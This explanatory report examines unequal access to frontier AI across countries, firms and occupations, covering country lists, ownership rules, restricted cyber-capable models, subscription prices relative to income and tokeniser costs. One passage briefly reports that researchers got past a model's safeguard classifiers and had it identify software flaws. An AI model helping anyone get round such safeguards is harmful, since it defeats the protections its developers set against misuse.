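# Measuring Unequal Access to Frontier AI Across Countries, Firms and Occupations

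## Frontier AI and the different meanings of access

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. Some countries, firms and occupations use these models every day, and others hardly at all. Governments and AI companies want to know how large the differences are and whether they will last. Microsoft, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of Claude) now publish indices of who uses AI and where.

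A health minister who asks whether a country's hospitals have access to the most capable AI models could mean at least five things: whether the hospitals are permitted to use a given model, whether they can afford it, whether their staff use it at all, how often they use it, and whether they use it for anything harder than editing letters. Hospitals can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. The underlying question is whether the models let hospitals do anything they could not do before.

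### Models, tokens and plans

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. An example from late 2026 is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends to software developers as the starting point for most difficult work. Astra will stop being a frontier model once stronger models overtake it, even if people can still use it as before. A country's people can therefore have better AI every year and remain just as far behind the frontier.

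Models read and write text in *tokens*, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about three-quarters of a word. The ratio differs in other languages, so the same message can take a different number of tokens, and have a different price, depending on the language.

Many current models also generate *reasoning tokens* before they answer, which are working text in which they break the request down and try out approaches. The user does not see these tokens, but OpenAI charges developers for them as output. OpenAI says a single response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If a model generates 10,000 reasoning tokens and then a 75-word reply of about 100 tokens, the developer pays for about 10,100 output tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as the reply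 contains.

Most people use these models through a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The companies offer a free plan and several paid ones, which differ in the models they include and how much use they allow. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the ordinary chat window gives users of the free plan and of Go, the entry-level subscription, a small, cheap model called Luna. Plus subscribers get a larger model, Sol, and only the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans include Astra there. Plus subscribers can use Astra in Work and Codex, separate tools that OpenAI builds for longer tasks and for programming. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that their allowance covers only 5 to 45 Astra messages in five hours, compared with 350 to 3,000 with Luna.

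Software reaches the same models through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model and get text back without a person using a chat window. A bank's customer-service system might call a model this way thousands of times a day. Developers pay by the token, and OpenAI charges from $10 for a million input tokens with Astra, or about 750,000 English words. According to OpenAI's *Managing billing for ChatGPT and the API platform*, this bill is separate from any ChatGPT subscription. Anthropic also keeps its Claude subscriptions separate from its API, except that its Max, Ultra and Team plans include a monthly API credit. A researcher who counts chat accounts misses everyone whose bank or employer calls a model on their behalf, and the number of API calls doesn't show how many people they serve.

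### From permission to results

*Availability* is whether a person or firm has permission to use a given model. A developer may decide this by country, by who owns the firm, or by approving customers one at a time (restricted release). OpenAI keeps one list of supported countries for ChatGPT and another for its API. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered the model to a limited number of organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. Permission can also vary within one subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not use always-on agents when the company introduced them in September, so people in wealthy countries can lack permission too. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, largely remove the need for permission, but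 users still have to pay for hardware.

*Affordability* is the price of a usable amount of a model relative to the buyer's income. It can be unequal where availability is equal, because a company may offer the same plan at the same price in rich and poor countries. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) acknowledges that Plus's price of $20 a month takes a larger share of income in poorer markets. That is $240 a year, or 0.4% of an income of $60,000 and 12% of an income of $2,000. A cheap plan may still not provide a usable amount if it limits the strongest model to a few messages. Some buyers have the money but no accepted way to pay. For example, OpenAI started accepting MoMo, a Vietnamese mobile wallet, for subscriptions on its website only in October 2026.

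The *adoption rate* is the share of a population, of people or of firms, that used AI at all in a stated period. The rate depends on both the population and the period. Someone who tried a chatbot once in January counts towards an annual rate but not towards a weekly rate in June. Adoption can be unequal even where affordability is equal, since ChatGPT's free plan is free everywhere. People may have no use for it in their work, have an employer who forbids it, or never have thought to try it. Language is another likely reason. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) reviews evidence that models perform considerably worse in languages that are scarce online.

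*Intensity* is how much AI a population uses, per person or per user. Two firms may each have half their staff on AI, and in one of them that half uses it daily while in the other it is once a month. "Per person" and "per user" are easy to confuse, and a simple identity connects them:

messages per head = adoption rate × messages per user

A country's messages per head can rise because more people start using AI or because existing users send more messages, and the figure alone does not show which has happened.

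*Depth of use* is how far users draw on the strongest models, on reasoning and on tools such as data analysis, rather than on basic chat. Users with equal intensity of use can still differ in depth. For example, ChatGPT's free plan allows unlimited everyday text chats, so a free user can send as many messages as a Pro subscriber without ever using Astra. OpenAI measures depth by counting reasoning tokens, because a model typically spends more effort on harder questions. This proxy is reasonable but can mislead when users change models. OpenAI advises that Astra at a low reasoning setting can outperform Sol at a high one, and that higher effort does not always give a better result. A user who switches from Sol to Astra may therefore generate fewer reasoning tokens while getting better work from a stronger model.

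A *capability gap* is a difference in what people, firms or countries can get done, rather than a difference in use. Two lawyers may put the same questions to the same model at the same setting, but the one who can spot a wrong citation will get more from the answers. Conversely, if a small model tidies up an email as well as a large one does, a difference in depth produces no capability gap in that task. Counts of messages or tokens don't measure capability gaps, so researchers have to test what people can do or look at what they produce.

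*Exposure*, the last of these terms, is the share of a job's work that AI could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. The other terms describe permission, price or use. Researchers usually estimate exposure from descriptions of the tasks that make up an occupation. A translator's job has high exposure even if their employer bans chatbots and they never use one, and a gardener's job has very little even if they ask a chatbot about aphids every evening. Newspaper figures for the percentage of jobs that AI "affects" often measure exposure, not who has access to AI.

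### First-level and second-level divides

Researchers who studied the spread of the internet faced the same difficulty a generation ago. Through the 1990s, most of them asked who was online. Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, argued that this question was becoming less useful as more people went online, and that researchers should also ask how well people could use the internet.

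The experiment behind the argument gave all participants equal access by design. In 2001 Hargittai brought 54 randomly chosen internet users from a suburban New Jersey county to a university site, gave each a choice of a PC or a Mac on the same fast connection, and asked them to find five things online: local cultural events, music to listen to, tax forms, art by children, and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. There was no time limit. Half the group found all five, taking between two and a half and about thirty minutes. Only 61% of participants found the comparison of candidates. They were better educated than internet users in general, so the differences among all users were probably wider. In today's terms, Hargittai measured a capability gap directly, by setting tasks and timing them, whereas most figures on AI are counts of use.

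This work led to a distinction between three levels of divide, which Daepp and Slaughter apply to AI. A *first-level divide* is a difference in who has the technology. A *second-level divide* is a difference in how often people who have it use it, what they use it for and how skilled they become. A *third-level divide*, added later, is a difference in the benefits and harms that follow. Availability, affordability and adoption belong to the first level, and intensity and depth to the second. The capability gap is closest to the third level, which also includes harms. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between access and agency.

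*Beyond Automation* (2025) describes how a second-level divide might persist. People who nominally have AI but work with tight quotas, unstable service or too little training use it only for occasional questions, while better-supported users build it into their daily routine and improve with practice. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey of Italian-speaking adults, examined both levels of the divide. Gender, age, education and income shaped who started using chatbots, and among those who had started, purposeful and productive use was associated with training and skill.

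### Two countries of 1,000 workers

The choice of measure can greatly change how access compares between countries, as an invented example shows. Countries A and B each have 1,000 workers. In one week, 600 workers in A use AI, mostly on free plans, and send 10 messages each. In B, only 100 workers use it, but they have the strongest model and send 80 messages each. A typical message uses 500 reasoning tokens in A and 5,000 in B.

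| In one week | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 60% | 10% | A |
| Messages per user | 10 | 80 | B |
| Messages per head | 6 | 8 | B |
| Reasoning tokens per message | 500 | 5,000 | B |
| Reasoning tokens per user | 5,000 | 400,000 | B |
| Messages sent by the median worker | 10 | 0 | A |

A's adoption rate is six times B's. B leads by a third in messages per head, but if its users sent 50 messages each instead of 80, its average would drop to 5 per head and it would fall behind A. B uses eighty times as many reasoning tokens per user, which combines an eightfold difference in intensity (80 messages against 10) with a tenfold difference in reasoning per message. Only the figure per message isolates depth. Averages per head can also fail to describe almost all workers. B averages 8 messages per head, but its median worker sends none, as the last row shows.

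Figures per user can also fall when adoption grows, even if no one uses AI less than before. If another 100 workers in B took up AI next week and used it as lightly as people do in A, B's adoption rate would double and its messages per head would rise from 8 to 9, but its reasoning tokens per user would fall from 400,000 to 202,500. For the same reason, figures per user can make access in a poor country look better than it is if only enthusiasts there pay for a subscription. OpenAI warns that Plus subscribers in lower-income markets may be more intensive users than the average resident.

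The table doesn't show which country gets more done. If each light user in A saves one hour a week, A gains 600 hours a week. B's 100 heavy users would each have to save six hours to match that, and whether they do depends on what they are working on and how good they are at it.

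## Where the most capable models are available, and to whom

The workers in the invented countries A and B used AI differently, but no company had forbidden any of them to use it. Many real people are not allowed to use the most capable models. For example, a hospital in Addis Ababa could have the money and trained staff to use Claude and still not be allowed to open an account, because Anthropic does not list Ethiopia as a supported country.

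A model is available to a person or firm on a given date if the developer's terms and the law allow them to use it through at least one product. A claim about "access to AI" can mislead if it does not specify the user, the model and the date. For example, ChatGPT is available in Kenya, but that does not mean a Kenyan bank could use the strongest model in existence in April 2026, when only about fifty organisations had access to it.

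### Country lists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of supported places but do not explain the omissions. OpenAI says it keeps no separate list of unsupported places, so readers have to identify them by comparing the lists with a map. The table shows the main gaps in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for its Gemini API, based on copies from April to June 2026. Populations are rounded.

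| Places | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini API | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba | No | No | No | 1.7 billion |
| Venezuela, Kosovo | No | No | Yes | 30 million |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No | 100 million |
| Ethiopia, DR Congo, Sudan, South Sudan, Yemen, Somalia, Mali, Libya, Nicaragua, Eritrea, Central African Republic | Yes | No | Yes | 400 million |

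China accounts for most of the people in the first row. The OpenAI and Google lists each leave out a little over a fifth of the world's population, and Anthropic's leaves out more than a quarter. The number of entries on a list is a poor guide to how many people it covers. Google's list is long partly because it includes Antarctica and the Heard and McDonald Islands, which have no permanent residents.

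US sanctions probably explain why Iran, Cuba and North Korea appear on none of the lists. They can't explain why Claude is missing from Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, since OpenAI and Google are also American companies and serve both countries. Anthropic has cited only general legal, regulatory and security risks for its restrictions.

People in Kinshasa can't use Claude but can use ChatGPT, so they lose little if the two companies' best models are about equally good. None of the three companies permits people in Shanghai to use its models. A study that used only Anthropic's list of supported countries would put both cities in the same category.

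A company can also have different availability lists for different products. Google's list covers the API and AI Studio, a site where developers try out models, but not the Gemini app that most people use. Google directs developers in unlisted places to its cloud platform, and requires AI Studio users to be 18 or older. OpenAI lists Greenland for ChatGPT but not for its API, and lists Ukraine "with certain exceptions".

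### Firms with owners in unsupported regions

Since September 2025 Anthropic has also restricted access to Claude based on who owns the customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars an organisation from using Claude if its ownership puts it under the control of a place where Claude is not permitted, wherever it operates. This includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

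Anthropic's reason was that Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argued that a foreign subsidiary would struggle to resist that pressure. It also worried that these companies would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, training one model on the answers of another.

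If a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, the firm is not allowed to use Claude, even though Singapore is a supported country. At 45%, the 50% test would not exclude the firm, but Anthropic could still do so under the broader wording about control. Indirect ownership is harder to judge because the announcement gives no method for counting it. If the Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company that owns 60% of the Singapore firm, it can outvote everyone else at both levels, but its share of the Singapore firm is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

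Anthropic justified the rule by citing adversarial states, but the 50% test applies to companies from any unsupported region. Read literally, it excludes a Kenyan business that an Ethiopian company owns, even though Kenya is a supported country. Country-level figures hide such cases because they don't separate firms that may use Claude from firms in the same country that may not.

### Products and features that reach some regions later

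People in much of Europe have often had to wait for access. Anthropic opened the Claude website to users in the US and the UK in July 2023. That October, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had extended it to 95 countries but not to Canada, where ChatGPT was already available. The 95 also excluded the countries of the European Union, which got the website only in May 2024, ten months after the launch.

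A list of supported countries shows delays to whole products but not to single features. The European Pro subscribers who could not use OpenAI's always-on agents in September 2026 all lived in supported places. A researcher who scored each country one if supported and zero if not would have given Germany and the United States the same score.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the public in any country. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the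 flaw.

A person who finds a flaw like this can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, all with headquarters in the United States. Seven are large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), two are security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), and the others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so at first price was not much of an obstacle for participants.

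Two months later Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on an electricity company that supplies a country of five million could leave the whole country without power, but would affect far fewer people than that. Most of the new members provide infrastructure to countries besides their own, however, so people who can't use the model may still benefit from safer software.

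In the same post, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand by that estimate. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced membership with three access levels that security professionals can apply for.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released a newer model in two versions on 9 June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, went on general sale.

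The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. When they block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a dangerous one gets through. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in their own company's code may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. This programmer can use Fable 5 for most work, but perhaps not for the task in which it most outperforms other models.

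Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both versions, even if they lived in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of US organisations, while Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to restore access for other partners, including those abroad.

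For nineteen days, a hospital in Germany or India could not use a product it had been paying for, because of a decision that neither its government nor Anthropic had made. Any country that relies on American models faces this risk, which does not appear in lists of supported countries.

### The arguments for and against restriction

The security argument for Glasswing is that it gives maintainers time to repair flaws before attackers can use Mythos Preview to find them. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic says checking, reporting and repairing them is now the slow part. Anthropic also said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such abilities to everyone. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, argued in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction was necessary because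 the software industry needed time to prepare.

The first objection to restricting access is that Anthropic chooses who gets it. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the scheme a departure from how companies had previously released their proprietary frontier models. Several of the first partners sell security products, which they could improve with a model that smaller competitors could not use. Organisations outside the scheme also have their own code that no partner will check. A bank in Lagos, for example, benefits when a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, but that does not fix flaws in the payment system its own staff wrote.

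Restriction can also rest on weak evidence. The June export controls followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the government made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide over something people could already do with other models.

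The case for giving partners a head start depends on whether they can repair their software before attackers get a comparable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Developers have new models before their customers do. Anthropic's staff and many of its partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks when the company announced it. The public first got a model of that class 63 days after the announcement, with the release of Fable 5. Even people in San Francisco can therefore be behind the frontier.

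The US government also gets access to some models before the public does. In June Anthropic promised its government partners expanded early access to models with new abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. The announcement included no such promise to other governments.

The gap in access between staff and customers may now grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, and that it had been facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners.

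Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for Anthropic's next model. This delay postpones the model for everyone, including Anthropic's staff, whereas the pause on release postpones new models only for the public. Staff can start using each new model for research on better models after a trial waiting period of 14 days.

### What exclusion costs if open-weight models are months behind

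People whom a company excludes from its models can turn to open-weight models, which no one can withdraw once the files are public. How much they lose by being excluded depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the ones they can't use.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American one, was 177. Raschka compared them with models on public sale, so they are further behind the strongest models inside the laboratories.

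Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests, about the same as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely explanation is that developers tune their models to tests they can see, in which case the longer figure is closer to what users would notice.

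In cybersecurity, the field in which Anthropic restricted its models, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, and uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to convert that lag into a difference in the length of task the models can handle. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For closed models this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). When the best closed model manages a 12-hour task, the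 best open one manages a task of about 7 hours.

Someone in Tehran who wants help with a letter or a tax calculation loses little by being excluded from closed models, provided they can get an open-weight model running. A software company that competes on the longest tasks loses more. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. The company would therefore get each new ability months after competitors with access to closed models.

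The open models Kimi and GLM are Chinese, so the largest population without permission to use American models has some of the strongest alternatives at home. Sudan and Myanmar have no comparable developers, so people there depend more on what foreign companies allow.

The lag gives defenders with early access a short head start. If open-weight models stay 6 to 7 months behind, they will match a model from April 2026 in October or November of that year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers need no one's permission to do this, while organisations that Anthropic has not approved may have to defend themselves with weaker tools than approved ones have. This is the strongest reason to widen access quickly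 once the first repairs are done.

### A user with a VPN

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a person's internet traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country. Suppose an accountant in Tehran connects through a server in Frankfurt and gets the same ChatGPT answers as a German user. The accountant uses the model, but it is not available to them, because availability depends on permission and OpenAI does not support access from Iran. OpenAI may suspend the account, and its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* adds that it blocks people who pay with a method from an unsupported country. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* requires users to be physically in a supported place and to have a phone number from one, and a VPN provides neither.

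ChatGPT counts as unavailable to the accountant, despite daily use, because the accountant could lose the account tomorrow with no right to complain. A hospital or a bank could hardly build its systems on such insecure access. People can often get round a ban that firms have to obey, so adoption in Iran can be above zero while availability is zero. Usage indices may miss this adoption, however, by counting the accountant as a user in Germany.

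Location rules also affect people who normally have access. A German who pays for Claude is not allowed to use it on a trip to Hong Kong. If someone takes a laptop to an unsupported country, ChatGPT may still show an error after they return home, until they clear the browser's stored data.

Google applies a different rule to Colab, its online service for running code. According to a copy of Google's documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved in June, access depends on the region of the Colab machine, not the user's region. A programmer in Yangon whose Colab machine is in Singapore would pass that check without a VPN, although Myanmar is not on Google's list.

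## What frontier AI costs relative to income

People who are allowed to use the strongest models still have to pay for them. For a subscription, affordability comes down to the share of income that a year of it takes:

share of income = monthly price × 12 ÷ annual income per head

The UN's Broadband Commission aims for a basic internet connection to cost less than 2% of income per head, which is a useful benchmark for AI prices.

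Subscriptions and API tokens have separate prices. Users also have to pay for a device and a data connection, even on free plans.

### The strongest model on each plan

The table gives US prices before tax in late 2026. The ChatGPT rows are based on OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The other rows are based on Google's *Get more out of Gemini* and Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* and *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

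| Plan | Price a month | Strongest model in the chat app | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | Luna | Unlimited everyday text; caps on files, images and data analysis |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | Luna | Higher caps than Free |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Sol | Astra only in Work and Codex, about 5 to 45 messages in five hours |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Astra | Limited Astra use, with more on dearer plans |
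| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Twice the free plan's use |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon | Four times the free plan's use |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 or 20 times Google AI Pro's use |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet | Limited use |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Opus | Fable only at extra cost |
| Claude Max | $100 | Fable | Five times Claude Pro's use, up to half of it on Fable |

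At all three companies, regular use of the strongest model in the chat app starts at about $100 a month. Access is more limited on the $20 plans. Plus has a small Astra allowance, Google AI Pro subscribers can use Carbon in Google Search in some countries, and Claude Pro subscribers can buy credits for Fable. No free plan includes the company's strongest model.

Companies can change how much a subscription buys without changing its price, so a record of monthly prices would miss these changes. In July 2026 Anthropic removed Fable 5 from the allowance of its $20 plan and gave those subscribers a single $100 credit, after which they had to pay API rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that Anthropic also cut the regular limits of its more expensive plans by a third, by ending a period of bonus use. OpenAI reduced the allowance of its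 $200 plan that autumn, saying that its models had become more efficient.

Some expensive plans are better value for people who already spend a lot on AI. According to Anthropic, Max includes $100 a month of API credit, as much as the plan costs. A developer who would have spent that much on the API anyway gets the subscription for free, while someone who only wants to chat with Fable pays the full $100.

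### Subscriptions as a share of income

The next table shows the annual US price of each ChatGPT plan as a share of income per head. The incomes are World Bank figures for 2023, rounded: about $80,000 in the United States, $20,000 in Poland, $2,500 in India and $1,900 in Nigeria. They are converted to dollars at market exchange rates. Economists often adjust incomes for local prices, since food and rent cost less in India than in the United States, but the table does not because ChatGPT does not cost less there.

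| Plan | Cost a year | United States | Poland | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, $8 | $96 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Plus, $20 | $240 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| Pro, $100 | $1,200 | 1.5% | 6% | 48% | 63% |
| Pro, $500 | $6,000 | 7.5% | 30% | 240% | 316% |

The cheapest plan that includes Astra in the chat window takes less than 2% of an average income in the United States, which meets the affordability threshold, but about three times that threshold in Poland. In India it takes almost half of an average income. Plus costs Americans less than a weekly coffee, but a year of Plus takes more than a month's income in both India and Nigeria.

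These figures are too low for most people, because a few high earners pull average income above what most people earn. A typical Indian would need to spend a larger share of income than the table shows. But the actual buyers may be office workers in Mumbai or Lagos who earn several times the average. Google also lets subscribers share a plan with family members, which lowers the cost per person.

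Exchange rates can also change the local price suddenly. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* says that OpenAI bills in dollars except in a limited set of countries. Nigeria's currency, the naira, fell from about 460 to the dollar in early 2023 to about 1,500 at the end of 2024, raising the price of a $20 monthly plan from roughly 9,000 naira to 30,000. The World Bank averages exchange rates over three years, so its 2023 income figure reflects little of that fall, and the shares of income for Nigeria are probably too low.

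### Low prices and free offers in India

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025, before any other country, and now charges ₹399 a month for it there. Engadget's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Go plan arrives in India only for under $5* gave the price of ChatGPT Plus at the time as ₹1,999, or $22.95, which implies an exchange rate of about 87 rupees to the dollar. At that rate, Go costs about $55 a year in India instead of $96, or 2.2% of income instead of 3.8%.

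OpenAI did not discount Plus, its better plan, in the same way. Plus costs slightly more in India than in the United States, perhaps because the Indian price includes tax. Google AI Pro also costs slightly more in India, at ₹1,950, but the cheaper Ultra plan costs ₹6,500, or about $75 instead of $100, according to The Tech Outlook's *Google AI Plus Plan Now Starts at $4.99/Month, Down From $7.99*. The discounted Ultra price is still 36% of an average Indian income. The price cut in the headline applied only to Google's cheapest plan. Anthropic says that the price of Claude Pro varies by region but offers no standing discounts on its individual plans.

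Companies also gave subscriptions away in India:

- In July 2025 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered a year of its $200 Pro plan to the 360 million customers of the phone company Airtel.
- In October 2025 Google gave subscribers to Jio, another phone company, 18 months of Google AI Pro. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, reports its value as ₹35,100, which is 18 months at the full price.
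- From 4 November 2025 OpenAI gave Indian users who signed up a free year of Go.

Google's offer was the more generous of the last two because it covered the company's standard plan. Go's main attraction at first was that it allowed ten times as many messages as the free plan. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced unlimited text chats with Luna for everyone, so Go now offers the same model as the free plan, with higher limits on files, images and data analysis. That month OpenAI also began showing advertisements in India on both the free plan and Go, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*.

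Use of ChatGPT in India grew quickly during the free year. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, claimed that weekly users there had doubled since January but gave no total (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, attributes the growth partly to low prices and says OpenAI had reported more than 100 million weekly users there in February.

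That growth is weak evidence of the free offer's effect. People who could not pay already had the free plan, so many who accepted a free year of Go were probably already ChatGPT users. The free plan also improved in the same period, and ChatGPT was growing in other countries. Singh attributed the growth to people finding the product more relevant, and said that turning use into paid subscriptions was difficult.

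Perplexity's offer comes closer to a test, because it ended earlier. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports that downloads surged and then dropped sharply, but use held up and revenue rose after the free period ended. Some people evidently valued the product enough to pay once they had tried it. An economist could learn more by comparing Airtel customers with similar people on other networks, who did not get the offer.

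The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warns that the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, so the first renewal figures will include people who forgot to cancel. OpenAI may already have found that ₹399 is too much for some. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some subscribers who tried to cancel, citing the price, were offered three months at ₹99 a month. A full year at ₹99 a month would cost about 0.5% of an average Indian annual income.

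### Why some languages need more tokens

Before a model reads text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The same message becomes more tokens in some languages than in others, so it costs more through the API in those languages.

Developers usually build a tokeniser from a large sample of text. The process starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often. In a sample that is mostly English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", then "the", until most common English words are single tokens. Hindi words appear too rarely for many of them to become single tokens, so they stay in fragments. Hindi text also starts out in more pieces, because the standard encoding stores an English letter in one byte and a Hindi character in three.

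Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared translations of the same text and found differences in length of up to 15 times. Newer tokenisers have narrowed the gap in large languages. When OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in 2024, it published token counts for one greeting of about fifteen words:

| Language | Older tokeniser | GPT-4o tokeniser | Ratio to English, older | Ratio to English, GPT-4o |
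|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Russian | 39 | 23 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

OpenAI chose the sentence and the twenty languages it reported, so the remaining gap may be larger in ordinary text and in smaller languages. Even at the newer ratio, language adds to the effect of lower income. Average income in the United States is 32 times that in India, so a message in English costs the average Indian 32 times as large a share of income as it costs the average American. The same message in Hindi costs about 41 times as large a share (32 × 31/24).

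Subscribers don't pay by the token, but those who write in a language that needs more tokens may reach limits sooner. Google's usage limits depend partly on the length of a chat, and a model can hold only a fixed number of tokens in one conversation.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

The price of a given quality of AI has fallen fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 estimated that a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop.

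The price of the strongest model has fallen much less than the price of 2022-quality models, which now cost almost nothing to use. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 when it launched in March 2023, and charges from $10 for Astra, a far better model.

People also use many more tokens than before, mainly because of agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. At each step, the software sends the model the whole task so far, including every file opened and every result received, and the developer pays for the model to read it all again.

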